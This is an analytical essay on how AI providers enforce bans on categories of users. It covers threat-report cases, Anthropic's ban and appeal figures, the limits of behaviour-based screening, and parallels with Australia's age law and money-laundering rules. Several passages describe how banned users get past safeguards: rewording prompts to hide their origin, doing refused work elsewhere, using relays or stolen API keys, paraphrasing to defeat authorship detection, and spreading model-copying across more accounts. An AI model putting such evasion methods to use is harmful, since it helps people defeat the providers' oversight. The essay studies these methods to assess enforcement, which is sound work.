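OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) counts more than 20 disrupted networks in 2024 up to October. A year later, the total since February 2024 had passed 40. OpenAI's reports from February to October 2026 describe at least 13 more cases, so the total is now probably above 50, though the company does not seem to have published a new one. A network can be one account or hundreds, so the count gives little indication of how many people lost access.

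Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year. The table also uses the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The percentages are calculated from rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
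| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Anthropic does not explain the 2026 jump on its page. More people were using Claude, and the company was closing resellers' accounts in bulk, which can inflate the total. A reseller that loses 100 accounts a week and replaces them all adds 2,600 bans in half a year, while its customers keep their access. Between August 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also added breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions to its description of what the total covers, which had previously mentioned only breaches of the Usage Policy.

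Anthropic does not break down the 11.4 million banned accounts by reason. Its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated policy violations, sign-up from an unsupported location and breaches of the terms of service among the grounds for a ban. The total combines bans on all these grounds, so nobody outside the company can tell how many resulted from a role ban. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which European law requires, covers only some features of Claude.ai.

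Anthropic reversed 42,000 of 11.4 million bans on appeal, or about 0.4%. The share of bans that were mistakes may be higher, because about 96% of the banned accounts in that period had no appeal. Many of those accounts belonged to people who had no case or had already opened another account. Others may have belonged to permitted users who gave up, missed the email or didn't think anyone would listen. The appeal form works only for someone logged in to the banned account, so an owner locked out by a thief can't use it.

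If the bans that weren't appealed were instead wrong as often as Anthropic found the appealed ones to be, 10.6% of the time, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans. This estimate is probably much too high, because people who know they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal than resellers are. But it is about 29 times the number of reversals, and the published figures don't show where the true number lies between the two.

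Reversals are also an imperfect count of mistaken bans among users who appealed. A reviewer who sees the same misleading signals as the software may uphold a wrong ban, as may have happened to some of the Russians living in Georgia. A reviewer may also reverse a correct ban to give the user a second chance. Some reversals are probably of bans from an earlier period. None of these figures includes false negatives, because users in a banned category whom Anthropic never noticed have nothing to appeal.

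Reversals rose from about 3 to 10.6 per 100 appeals, possibly because Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts. It may instead have become better at correcting mistakes, for instance because the identity checks introduced in April gave wrongly flagged users a way to prove their case. Either change would raise the reversal rate, so the rate alone doesn't show whether enforcement became worse or better for users.

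### What the reports leave out

The threat reports cover a tiny part of this enforcement. Even the February distillation case, with about 24,000 accounts, would be only 0.2% of the accounts Anthropic banned in that half-year, and several of OpenAI's cases involved a single account. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. OpenAI's October 2025 report on Chinese government users was also based on selected cases.

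Careless users are probably overrepresented, because many of the people in these reports gave themselves away:

- Some scam workers in Cambodia stated their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.
- The promoters of the fake think tank asked ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian, but they wrote the request in Russian.
- Users who drafted emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, although Hong Kong normally uses Traditional characters.
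- A French-speaking data thief exposed the address of his own server and the password to one of his tools.

These investigators would have lacked most of the evidence they relied on if the users had written in English, uploaded no office documents and never mentioned a job. Users are also learning to hide their use of AI. Scammers and propagandists have asked ChatGPT to write without em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of AI writing.

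A careful user can still be caught through what they do outside the chat. The think tank's operators hid behind VPNs, but their public posts led OpenAI to them. This kind of detection works for propaganda and fraud, which need an audience, but much less well for the military analyst whose summary goes to one commander. The reports may therefore focus on influence operations, scams and hacking partly because these are easiest to see from outside.

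Enforcement can also take a long time. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian group that invented seven journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names, the earliest from July 2025. If the group used ChatGPT from the beginning, it started about 15 months before the report came out.

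Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period to August 2026, apart from one distillation case. It credits the models' safeguards with limiting harmful cyber work, and it may well be right. The lack of cases is hard to interpret, though, because Fable 5 had been on sale only since June and was shut down for nearly three weeks of that time, and the findings would not include any misuse that went undetected.

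Providers also choose which cases to publish. Most published cases come from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. American and allied armed forces hardly appear, although they are often paying customers whose prompts the provider may be unable to read. The selection isn't purely political, since Anthropic's September report also covers commercial spyware vendors. Still, the number of cases from each country mainly reflects where providers look and whom they are willing to name.

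Outsiders can check parts of a report and sometimes correct it. OpenAI first rated "Stop News" in category three of the Breakout Scale, partly because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites. OpenAI lowered its rating to two. In the think tank case, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of the researchers listed by the institute say it falsely claimed an affiliation with them. Microsoft described one of the Russian spies' techniques two months before Anthropic did.

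All these checks concern what happened outside the model. Nobody outside the company can examine the prompts, the account records or the reasoning behind a phrase like "high confidence". Anthropic's September report lists technical indicators that defenders can look for on their own systems, but Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. An attribution that is "consistent with public reporting" is also weaker corroboration than it seems, because the public reporting may rest on another company's private evidence.

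The users' claims need checking too. Much of what OpenAI learned about China's "cyber special operations" came from status reports that the user wanted edited, and people who write such reports have reasons to make their unit look busy. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the claims, including the campaign's unusual hashtag, a website targeting dissidents, a fake obituary of one critic and accounts impersonating another. It could not check others, such as claims of offline harassment. The user reported that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of them received more than 300 shares or comments.

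### After the ban

Some banned users come back to the same provider. OpenAI exposed "Stop News" in October 2024, and a year later it reported closing new accounts that were writing for the same fake news outlets. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers another returning group, an Iranian influence operation known as Storm-2035. OpenAI finds that large scam centres "very often" try to restart after a disruption, making some changes to avoid detection. After it closed the Poipet accounts, OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the group to return, but it did not say what those steps were.

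Other cases involve displacement, in which banned users move to another account, provider or downloadable model. In 2024 OpenAI closed the accounts of an operation it called "A2Z". Anthropic later disrupted an influence operation on Claude and published a report, from which OpenAI recognised the same actor. The case supports sharing information, as OpenAI argues, but it also shows that OpenAI's ban had not stopped the actor from using a leading American model. OpenAI learned this only from Anthropic's report.

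Many operators already use several models, so they don't need to move to a new one. The writer of the African articles used ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. "Stop News" used ChatGPT to write video prompts that were apparently meant for another company's model. The reports on "cyber special operations" mention Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the unit's own computers, where no provider can close an account.

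That case also shows that a refusal may change little. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked for help wording a status report on the same campaign. The operators had done the forbidden part elsewhere and returned to ChatGPT for the editing. OpenAI learned from this request that the campaign had gone ahead, and it lost that source of information when it closed the account.

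Bans seem to have some effect. When "Stop News" returned, it generated far fewer images than before, and VIGINUM noticed the same drop after Meta and OpenAI published their findings. The operation's audience also stayed small, with 172 followers on its main X account in August 2025. But nobody can tell how much of this was due to the ban, since the original operation wasn't popular either.

The number of banned groups known to have returned is a minimum. OpenAI could recognise "Stop News" because the operators kept the names of their fake outlets. If they had also changed the names, the topics and the language of their prompts, OpenAI might have counted them as a new network or missed them. "None reported" in the table therefore covers groups that gave up, moved to another model, or returned to ChatGPT or Claude undetected.

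A ban is also hard to enforce when attackers use someone else's account. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who broke into companies and took their AI access keys. They used one key, which belonged to a legitimate business, for about three weeks to target other organisations. Cancelling a stolen key stops the attack, but it also interrupts the business's own use of the key, and the attackers can switch to another stolen key.

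## Whether screening by behaviour works for other categories

Many of the people in the threat reports gave themselves away, and others came to a provider's attention through a tip. To find banned users without that kind of help, a provider has to screen every account. OpenAI does this for age, and if the method works tolerably well for minors, a provider might hope to find campaign workers, soldiers or foreign-controlled companies in the same way. That hope involves three separate questions:

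- Would a screen that finds minors in ChatGPT also find them in another language, in voice chats, or in API traffic with no history?
- Could a provider use the same method to find members of a different category?
- Would a screen keep working once people knew what it looked for?

Screening by behaviour may work for one category but not another. Suppose a provider identifies pupils by noticing that they stop sending messages during lessons. This method works in any language, but it is useless for finding soldiers, and it misses any pupil who sends a few messages in class.

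### Four premises

The argument that behaviour-based screening generalises depends on four premises about the banned category:

1. Members behave differently from permitted users.
2. The provider can see the difference.
3. The difference is costly to hide.
4. Members are common enough for a flag to mean something.

If the first premise is false, the screen has nothing to detect. If only the fourth is false, the screen flags members, but most of the users it flags are not members. Using the screen in a new setting mainly puts the second premise in doubt, while users' awareness of the screen puts the third in doubt.

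### What models infer from chats and posts

Language models can often guess facts about a writer from ordinary text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first broad study of this ability in pretrained models, found that anonymising the text did not protect the writers.

More recent evidence comes from real chats. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users described themselves and asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to guess these three facts from the remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a group that the model found with the share of its guesses for that group that were right.

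| Fact about the user | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the commonest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country of residence | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

All the users were adults, so the test did not measure how well a model finds minors, but it shows how often a model mistakes older people for younger ones. Of the users Llama placed in the youngest bracket, 18 to 24, 40% were older. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Its written explanations show that it treated contemporary interests, such as 3D modelling software, as a sign of youth.

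The score for country looks good enough to help enforce a regional ban. But although Llama was right 98% of the time when it placed someone in Pakistan, it found only 53% of the Pakistani users. It often took the others for Americans or Britons because they wrote fluent English or had advanced technical skills. A provider that relied on such guesses would miss many of the skilled engineers it worries about most. Llama recognised Brazilians largely by their Portuguese, so it might well place the Brazilian student in Chicago in Brazil. Place names may also have raised the score, because the researchers seem to have used their name-finding software only to count disclosures, not to remove them.

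There seems to be no public test of whether a model can recognise soldiers, so the closest evidence is on occupation in general. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, gave several models 50 tweets from each of 383 Twitter users. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the correct occupational group for 78% of users when there were 18 broad groups, and for 62% when there were 38 narrower ones.

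Newer models would probably do better, but the test was fairly easy. The users had verified accounts and filled-in profiles, and many presumably posted in a professional capacity. The researchers worked out the correct answers by reading the same people's profiles and tweets, so each job must have left some trace in public. Occupation is also the wrong target for a ban on armies. A model could correctly infer from an army nurse's questions about staff rotas that she is a nurse, yet miss that she works for the army.

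Patterns of use can reveal something about a person's job even without the text of their conversations. In a simulation described in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), researchers guessed simulated users' occupations from the AI agents they used. The right occupation, out of 923, was among the top three guesses 58.9% of the time. However, a language model had invented the users and their choice of agents from the occupations, so the simulation assumed much of the link between job and behaviour that a real screen would have to find.

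The gap between a trait and a role is clearest in politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models reliably identified people's political leanings from forum posts, even posts that were not explicitly political. Political leanings may be harder to infer from chat histories. Zaman and Garimella also had Llama guess the voting preferences of 212 of the Indian users, and its F1 score was only 0.52. But if 400 of 1,000 users favour a candidate and two of them work for her, even a model that guessed perfectly would flag 398 other supporters along with the two staffers. The provider would also have built a record of its users' politics, which many people would find more troubling than the letters it was trying to stop.

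A provider also needs examples of known members to build a screen, and a way to detect its errors. Many OpenAI users give an age under 18 at sign-up, and each adult who is flagged and then passes an age check reveals a mistake. OpenAI says that running the system helps it learn which signals improve accuracy. Campaign workers and soldiers don't identify themselves at sign-up, and a person wrongly flagged as a soldier has no document to prove otherwise, so a provider could run such a screen for years without learning its error rate.

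### New topics, short texts and voices

Systems that guess writers' traits from text have long had trouble with new settings. Malvina Nissim, a linguist at the University of Groningen, points out that systems for guessing age and gender from English social media reached about 80% accuracy but did much worse when the topic or platform changed even moderately. They had learned clues tied to the subject. For instance, a system trained on a student forum may learn to associate talk of exams with youth, and then underestimate the ages of trainee accountants in their thirties.

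A related task is deciding whether two texts have the same author. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) reports that models did substantially worse when the texts came from different genres, such as a review and a forum post. Training on more varied text recovered much of the loss, and the score for comparing reviews with forum posts came close to the 0.77 achieved within forum posts alone. So a provider could probably adapt a screen to a new setting if it had examples from there. OpenAI has such examples for age in its own app, but it usually doesn't know the age of anyone behind an API request.

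API requests are also short, so an app that forwards a single question about a contract gives the provider almost no evidence about the user. In *GerAV* (2026), a test on German text, accuracy was 0.09 higher when models compared a writer's combined messages instead of single ones, and the best model stopped improving at around 500 words. Identifying age may take far more text. Among the users whose age bracket Llama got right and kept right, it needed a median of 70% of their history, compared with 5% for country and gender. The donors had sent about a thousand messages each on average, so even 5% could be dozens of messages.

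Sometimes an app is easier to classify than its users. If the app company instructs the model to help pupils with their homework, the provider can infer that many users are minors without studying any of them, and can ask the company what safeguards it has.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, a paper by Chinese researchers, tested whether minors could still be detected when the setting changed. The training dialogues contained explicit clues to the speaker's life stage, while the 1,665 test dialogues contained none and came from different scenarios. Half of the test speakers were minors.

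| System | Minors found | Adults wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional classifier trained on the explicit dialogues | 64% | about 31% |
| Gemini, asked directly | 88% | about 18% |
| Gemini with the researchers' added instructions and checks | 90% | about 6% |

The conventional classifier adapted badly, while the best system did well on dialogues that people also find hard. Fifty adults who read 40 of the dialogues, most chosen to be difficult, were right 73% of the time. But the dialogues were all synthetic and in Chinese, and the researchers did not test the system on a live service. If one user in ten were a minor, as on ChatGPT, about 38% of the best system's flags would be wrong. The researchers advise against using its output alone for high-stakes automated decisions.

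A change in how a minor writes can mislead a model. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. The teenager had written the most formal one. Claude Fable 5 matched it correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 did so in 4 of 42. When Lee removed the three options and asked for an age, Fable 5 came close to the correct age in 26% of trials and three other models never did.

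Lee chose these texts because they contradicted the stereotype, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur. The result still matters for chatbots, since many minors use them for schoolwork and may write to them as they would to a teacher. Lee also found, probably more importantly for screening, that five of the six models were no more accurate when they stated higher confidence. DeepSeek V4 reported 88% confidence on average but was right 23% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If a provider flagged users based on such scores, raising the threshold would not reduce wrong flags. Confidence scores were much more informative in the Chinese test, so a provider would have to check them for each model and setting.

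Voice chats cause further problems. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports tests of general AI models on audio of children. In the largest set, of 756 attempts, Gemini judged the child to be over 18 in about 6% of its answers, and in a smaller set Nvidia's Nemotron did so in more than 22%. Gemini was also inconsistent in one set of 84 attempts, wrongly judging 3.6% of the children to be over 13 but 9.5% to be over 18.

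GPT-4o gave no usable answer in two sets of 84 attempts. An app that treats a missing answer as "adult" would have let all of those children through as adults, while one that treats it as "child" would have let none through. The app's developer makes that choice, and it made more difference here than the choice of model.

### When people hide

Users lose nothing by leaving out explicit statements of their age or nationality, but a model may still infer these facts. Llama guessed most users' countries after researchers had removed such statements.

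Rewriting the whole text does more to hide who wrote it. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) cites research in which using a language model to paraphrase a text or imitate another style made its author harder to verify. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that moves each student's writing towards the average of a group with a similar style. The researchers tested it against simulated attackers who had the students' other posts and tried to pick the author of each rewritten one. On two of the three datasets, nearly all the rewriting methods they compared left about the same risk of identification, so a user may not need a specialised tool.

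These experiments are about identifying an individual author, but a screen for a category can also use the subject of a request. If a pupil has a chatbot rewrite "help me with my maths homework" in formal prose, the request still contains the quadratic equation. If someone who wants a spreadsheet formula has a chatbot remove a Russian turn of phrase, the provider sees only a request for a formula. Rewriting, which takes one extra request to any chatbot, therefore weakens screens most for categories whose members ask for ordinary things, because style and language were the only clues in the text.

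Bulk copying of a model is much harder to hide because the copier needs a lot of answers. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, 24,000 accounts exchanged an average of about 670 messages each with Claude. To lower the average to 100, the three labs behind the campaigns would have needed 160,000 accounts. Assuming an account costs $20, that would raise the bill from about $480,000 to $3.2 million, and the extra accounts would need payment cards and network addresses that don't link them to each other. A rich lab could afford this, but each further step to avoid detection would cost more.

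### One hundred members among a million accounts

The fourth premise is about arithmetic, and a screen can fail on it even if the other three hold. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI defended its age software by saying that it met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Suppose a provider had an equally good screen for military intelligence officers, one that missed 12% of them, the figure reported for minors, and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, the rate assumed in the earlier ChatGPT example.

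Among a million accounts, 100 belong to such officers. The screen catches 88 of them, but it also flags 5% of the other 999,900 accounts, or 49,995. Fewer than 2 in every 1,000 of the 50,083 flags are correct. For minors, who held a tenth of accounts, the same error rates made two thirds of the flags correct.

The general formula, where *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of members caught and *f* the share of permitted users wrongly flagged, is:

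share of flags that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A flag from this screen multiplies the odds of membership by 17.6 (88% divided by 5%). It raises the odds that a user is a minor from 1:9 to about 2:1, but the odds that a user is one of the officers rise only from 1:9,999 to about 1:570.

Raising the threshold helps very little. The strictest setting in the earlier example misses 30% of members and wrongly flags 1% of others, so it would catch 70 officers among about 10,000 flags. For half of the flags to be right while still catching 88 officers, the screen could wrongly flag only about one in 11,400 permitted users. Human review wouldn't solve the problem either. At ten minutes per account, reviewing 50,083 accounts would take more than 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work, and the reviewer would often see only the same ambiguous text that the screen did.

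Combining several screens is more promising. If a second screen had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, running it on the flagged accounts would leave 77 officers among about 2,600 flags. A third such screen would leave 68 among 193, and a fourth 60 among 66. The provider would then have missed 40 of the 100 officers, but about 91% of its flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes are usually related, because whatever misleads one screen tends to mislead the next. A military historian who asks about troop movements, reads Russian and works at night might be flagged by all four.

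Investigators avoid the problem by starting from a lead. If a tip or a shared payment card narrows the search to 200 accounts, half of which belong to officers, the same weak screen flags 88 officers and five other people.

### Five categories compared

| Category | Do members behave differently? | Can the provider see it? | Is it costly to hide? | Are members common enough? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
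| Minors | Often, but less so near 18 | In its own app; barely in API traffic | Partly; schoolwork is hard to disguise | Yes on ChatGPT; doubtful on Claude | Works roughly, with an appeal |
| Campaign workers | Only when they send mass messages | Sometimes, through voter files or mailing tools | No; they can copy the text out | Probably not | Finds some mass mailings, not staff |
| Soldiers | Rarely | Rarely; some work on closed networks | No | No, on a consumer service | Fails |
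| Foreign-controlled firms | No | No; the evidence is in ownership records | No | Unknown | Fails |
| Bulk copying of a model | Yes | Yes, by comparing accounts | Yes | Rare, but the clues are strong | Works best |

Screening for minors does well in the table partly because a wrongly flagged adult can prove their age, a factor that none of the premises covers. The same error rate would be much harder to defend in screening for soldiers, even if they were as common as minors, because a wrongly flagged civilian could not easily prove that they aren't a soldier.

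Screening by behaviour fails for foreign-controlled firms because what their users write may not indicate who controls the firm. A good guess about a user's country doesn't help, because the staff of a Chinese-owned firm's Singapore subsidiary may be Singaporeans who write about payroll in English. If the firm runs a customer-service chatbot, most of the text that reaches the provider comes from the firm's customers, so a Chinese-owned games company could send mainly complaints in Spanish from players in Mexico.

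Bulk copying shows that the fourth premise depends on the quality of the clues as well as on how rare the banned accounts are. Accounts used for copying are a tiny share of all accounts, but very few permitted customers run hundreds of accounts that send variations of one prompt and share payment methods. If a clue wrongly flags only one account in a million, a provider can use it to look for something rare. The evidence for this is weaker than for age because it comes from Anthropic's description of the cases it caught. A test would need to include copying campaigns that Anthropic didn't already know about.

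### Conduct and status

Bulk copying is also the only category in the table defined by what people do. The other four concern who people are, which the provider has to infer from their behaviour. Screening for conduct often carries over better to new settings because, as with use bans in general, much of the evidence is in the request. A classifier may perform worse in some languages, but it can check new accounts and API traffic because it doesn't need a history or a payment record.

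A user who tries to avoid detection under a ban on conduct may also end up mostly complying with it. A campaign that wants to avoid notice under OpenAI's ban on mass messages can write 12 letters instead of 40,000, and then it is hardly breaking the rule. A ban on armies, however, still covers a soldier who hides every sign of his job. Users can still defeat a screen for conduct by splitting up a task, but this takes effort and often slows the work down.

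Wrong flags are also easier to correct when a ban covers content rather than a category of user. If a classifier mistakes a chemistry lesson for instructions on making a weapon, a reviewer can read the request and see the mistake. But a reviewer checking whether a flagged user is a historian or an intelligence officer may have no evidence beyond what the screen already used.

Screening by behaviour fails when the forbidden behaviour looks like ordinary work. The consultancy analyst's requests for summaries look much like anyone else's. Even bulk copying can resemble legitimate use. A textbook publisher might ask for 50,000 variations of an arithmetic problem, and researchers who audit a model may send it the same questions thousands of times. Neither would usually need hundreds of accounts, so a provider can tell them apart from a large copying campaign. But a small campaign run from one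 account would look much like either.

Screening by behaviour is hardest in security work, because a tester and an attacker may send identical requests. When they do, no screen can tell them apart, so a provider that wants to serve only the tester has to vet users before giving them access.

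## Whether a ban that can be evaded is worth keeping

A provider can vet a few thousand security testers one by one. It cannot do that for everyone who might be 15 or might work for a Chinese company, and screening by behaviour finds only some of them. This suggests an argument for giving up role bans altogether:

1. Providers will fail to catch many banned users.
2. A rule that fails to stop them does no good.
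3. The costs of the rule fall on permitted users.
4. Rules on use would prevent the same harm.

If all four claims are true, providers should keep their use bans and drop the rest.

A ban that most banned users evade may still keep out the others or change what the evaders do, so widespread evasion doesn't show that the ban is useless. AI companies publish almost no data on the size of these effects, but researchers have measured them for some older exclusions in banking and social media.

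### Why banned users get through

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. A platform that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, about four-fifths of its earlier level.

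Most of these children had not needed to trick anyone. The most common reason they gave for still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%), while 37.1% had listed an age of 16 or more and 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Few had used a VPN or had a parent help them. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update, adds that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed.

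The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that platforms have barely deployed the checks, so nobody has properly tested the law. Its members have products to sell, but the regulator's survey suggests the same thing.

Many banned users get through, some of them because companies don't try very hard to stop them. OpenAI left test accounts in the adult version of ChatGPT after their users said they were 13, and Anthropic could have found Ant Financial with an ordinary ownership check. Companies could act on evidence like this without new technology. There is no similarly easy fix for relays or for soldiers who use personal accounts.

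The number of accounts closed is a poor guide to how many users evade a ban. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million Australian accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*, and three months later 42% of the children surveyed still had an account.

### What a leaky rule still does

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 Australian adolescents over the same period. At the end of it, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. The main test compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, who should differ in little except the law, and showed no clear gap. It therefore did not confirm the law's apparent effect on daily social media use, which fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and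 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

That test would probably have missed an effect as small as stopping one teenager in ten, because the researchers planned their sample to detect a difference between 90% daily use and 45%. The University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) calls the results an early snapshot.

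The law may also be working indirectly. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. People join social networks largely because their friends are there, so each child who leaves makes it a little easier for the next to leave. The Australian government compares the law to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), and many teenagers break those laws too.

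This benefit probably won't carry over to chatbots. A pupil who uses ChatGPT for algebra gets the same help whether or not her friends use it, so removing some minors does little to discourage the others.

Banks have policed their customers for decades, at far greater expense. Rules against money laundering require them to identify customers, judge how risky they are, and report suspicious payments. Pol (2020) estimates in *Anti-money laundering* that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures as about $3 billion recovered out of $3 trillion in criminal funds, at a cost of more than $300 billion. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated.

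The 0.1% also counts only money that authorities intercepted, so it misses the drug dealer who keeps cash under the floor because no bank will take it. But a review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter looked for wider effects and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). The review did find that banks' reports help investigators build cases against drug traffickers and other criminals.

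Whether such a rule does any good therefore depends on its purpose, and officials don't agree on one. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, asked policy makers and prosecutors around the EU what the policy was for, and their answers ranged from reducing crime to confiscating assets to complying with international recommendations. A provider's ban on, say, Russian-controlled companies could aim to keep them all out, slow them down, give investigators leads, or satisfy a government. The banking record is discouraging on keeping prohibited customers out or slowing them down, and better on producing leads. But a provider can gather leads by monitoring accounts for misuse, without a ban.

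In some ways AI companies have a harder job than banks. Bank customers must identify themselves by law, and a launderer has to keep control of an account until the money comes out, whereas someone who uses a model needs only the answer. AI companies do have a stronger motive than banks to enforce a ban against labs that copy their models, because those labs are rivals, while a launderer is often a profitable customer. That motive doesn't apply to a 15-year-old who pays for a subscription.

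### Organisations with something to lose

Defenders of role bans can reply that large organisations obey rules that individuals ignore, because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. There is some evidence for this. American defence contractors seem to have avoided Llama until Meta exempted them. Anthropic also expected its ownership rule to cost it revenue, which makes sense only if it expected some customers to leave.

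But banks are large and have a great deal to lose, and regulators have fined virtually every big one in the United States and Western Europe for breaking money-laundering rules. Nazzari and Reuter report that the violations often involved the board, and that repeated fines did not hurt share prices. So size alone doesn't make an organisation comply. It also has to expect to lose more by breaking the rule than it gains. ByteDance's engineers and Ant's staff broke only Anthropic's terms, and the likely penalty was the loss of accounts that the rule denied them anyway. A Texan defence contractor would risk a lawsuit and its government business.

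Australia's platforms may be another example. They removed millions of accounts when the law came in, but by 20 October 2026 the regulator, eSafety, was still preparing its first court case against them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). eSafety has to show that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and finding children with accounts is not enough (eSafety, *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). In November, the law was also being challenged in the country's highest court (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia’s highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

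Sanctions lists are the closest parallel to Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies. A government publishes the names of people and firms, and banks compare their customers with the list. This works against anyone who banks under their own name. A listed person can evade it by opening an account through a shell company, which has no real business, so the list's effectiveness depends on how well the owners of such companies are checked.

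Those checks are poor. In a field experiment that began in 2010, researchers posing as consultants emailed nearly 3,800 firms that set up companies and asked which identity documents they would need. About half the replies did not ask for certified photo ID, and a quarter asked for no photo ID at all, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Governments then tightened the rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a second round in 2020–21 found no improvement and perhaps a decline. Some firms may have asked for more documents before completing a sale, but that was equally true in both rounds.

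A related experiment tested whether gatekeepers look harder at riskier customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, set up twelve companies and used them to request accounts from 12,000 banks and other financial firms. They varied the country of incorporation and the wording so that some requests looked far more suspicious than others. This made almost no difference to the replies. They think staff followed a standard script, which would put honest customers through the same paperwork as crooks without stopping many crooks.

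The comparison with AI holds quite closely, which is discouraging. The Singapore subsidiary with a Luxembourg parent is the sort of structure whose real owners banks fail to identify, and Anthropic has less legal power than a bank to demand the ownership records.

A written ban also gives a provider grounds to act when it learns that a customer is covered. If a customer's website says the company belongs to a group in Shenzhen, Anthropic can close the account without proving misuse. The ban adds little against resellers, because Anthropic's terms forbid unauthorised resale wherever the buyers live. The drawback is that when many people break a rule and few are punished, the provider can choose whom to punish. Russians in Tbilisi who lost their accounts had no way to learn why others had kept theirs.

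### What evasion costs the evader

Evading a ban often costs users no extra money, which weakens the remaining defence, that even successful evasion is a burden. Programmers in China who break Anthropic's ban by using relays pay less than Americans who buy from Anthropic directly. The ban doesn't cause this discount, so if Anthropic opened its service to China, some customers would probably stay with the relays for the price.

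People who evade a ban through relays may get worse answers, since some relays swap in a cheaper model. But even if half of a relay's answers were worthless, a dollar's worth of good answers would cost only 28 cents at the common rate of 14 cents for a dollar's worth of use. Bad answers do much more harm to anyone who can't tell them from good ones, and that is more likely to be a student than a software company that tests its code.

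People who evade the ban through relays may also lose privacy, but that risk can't deter those who don't know about it. If relays sell their customers' records to AI developers, which is unverified, evading the ban even contributes to the copying that the ban is partly meant to prevent.

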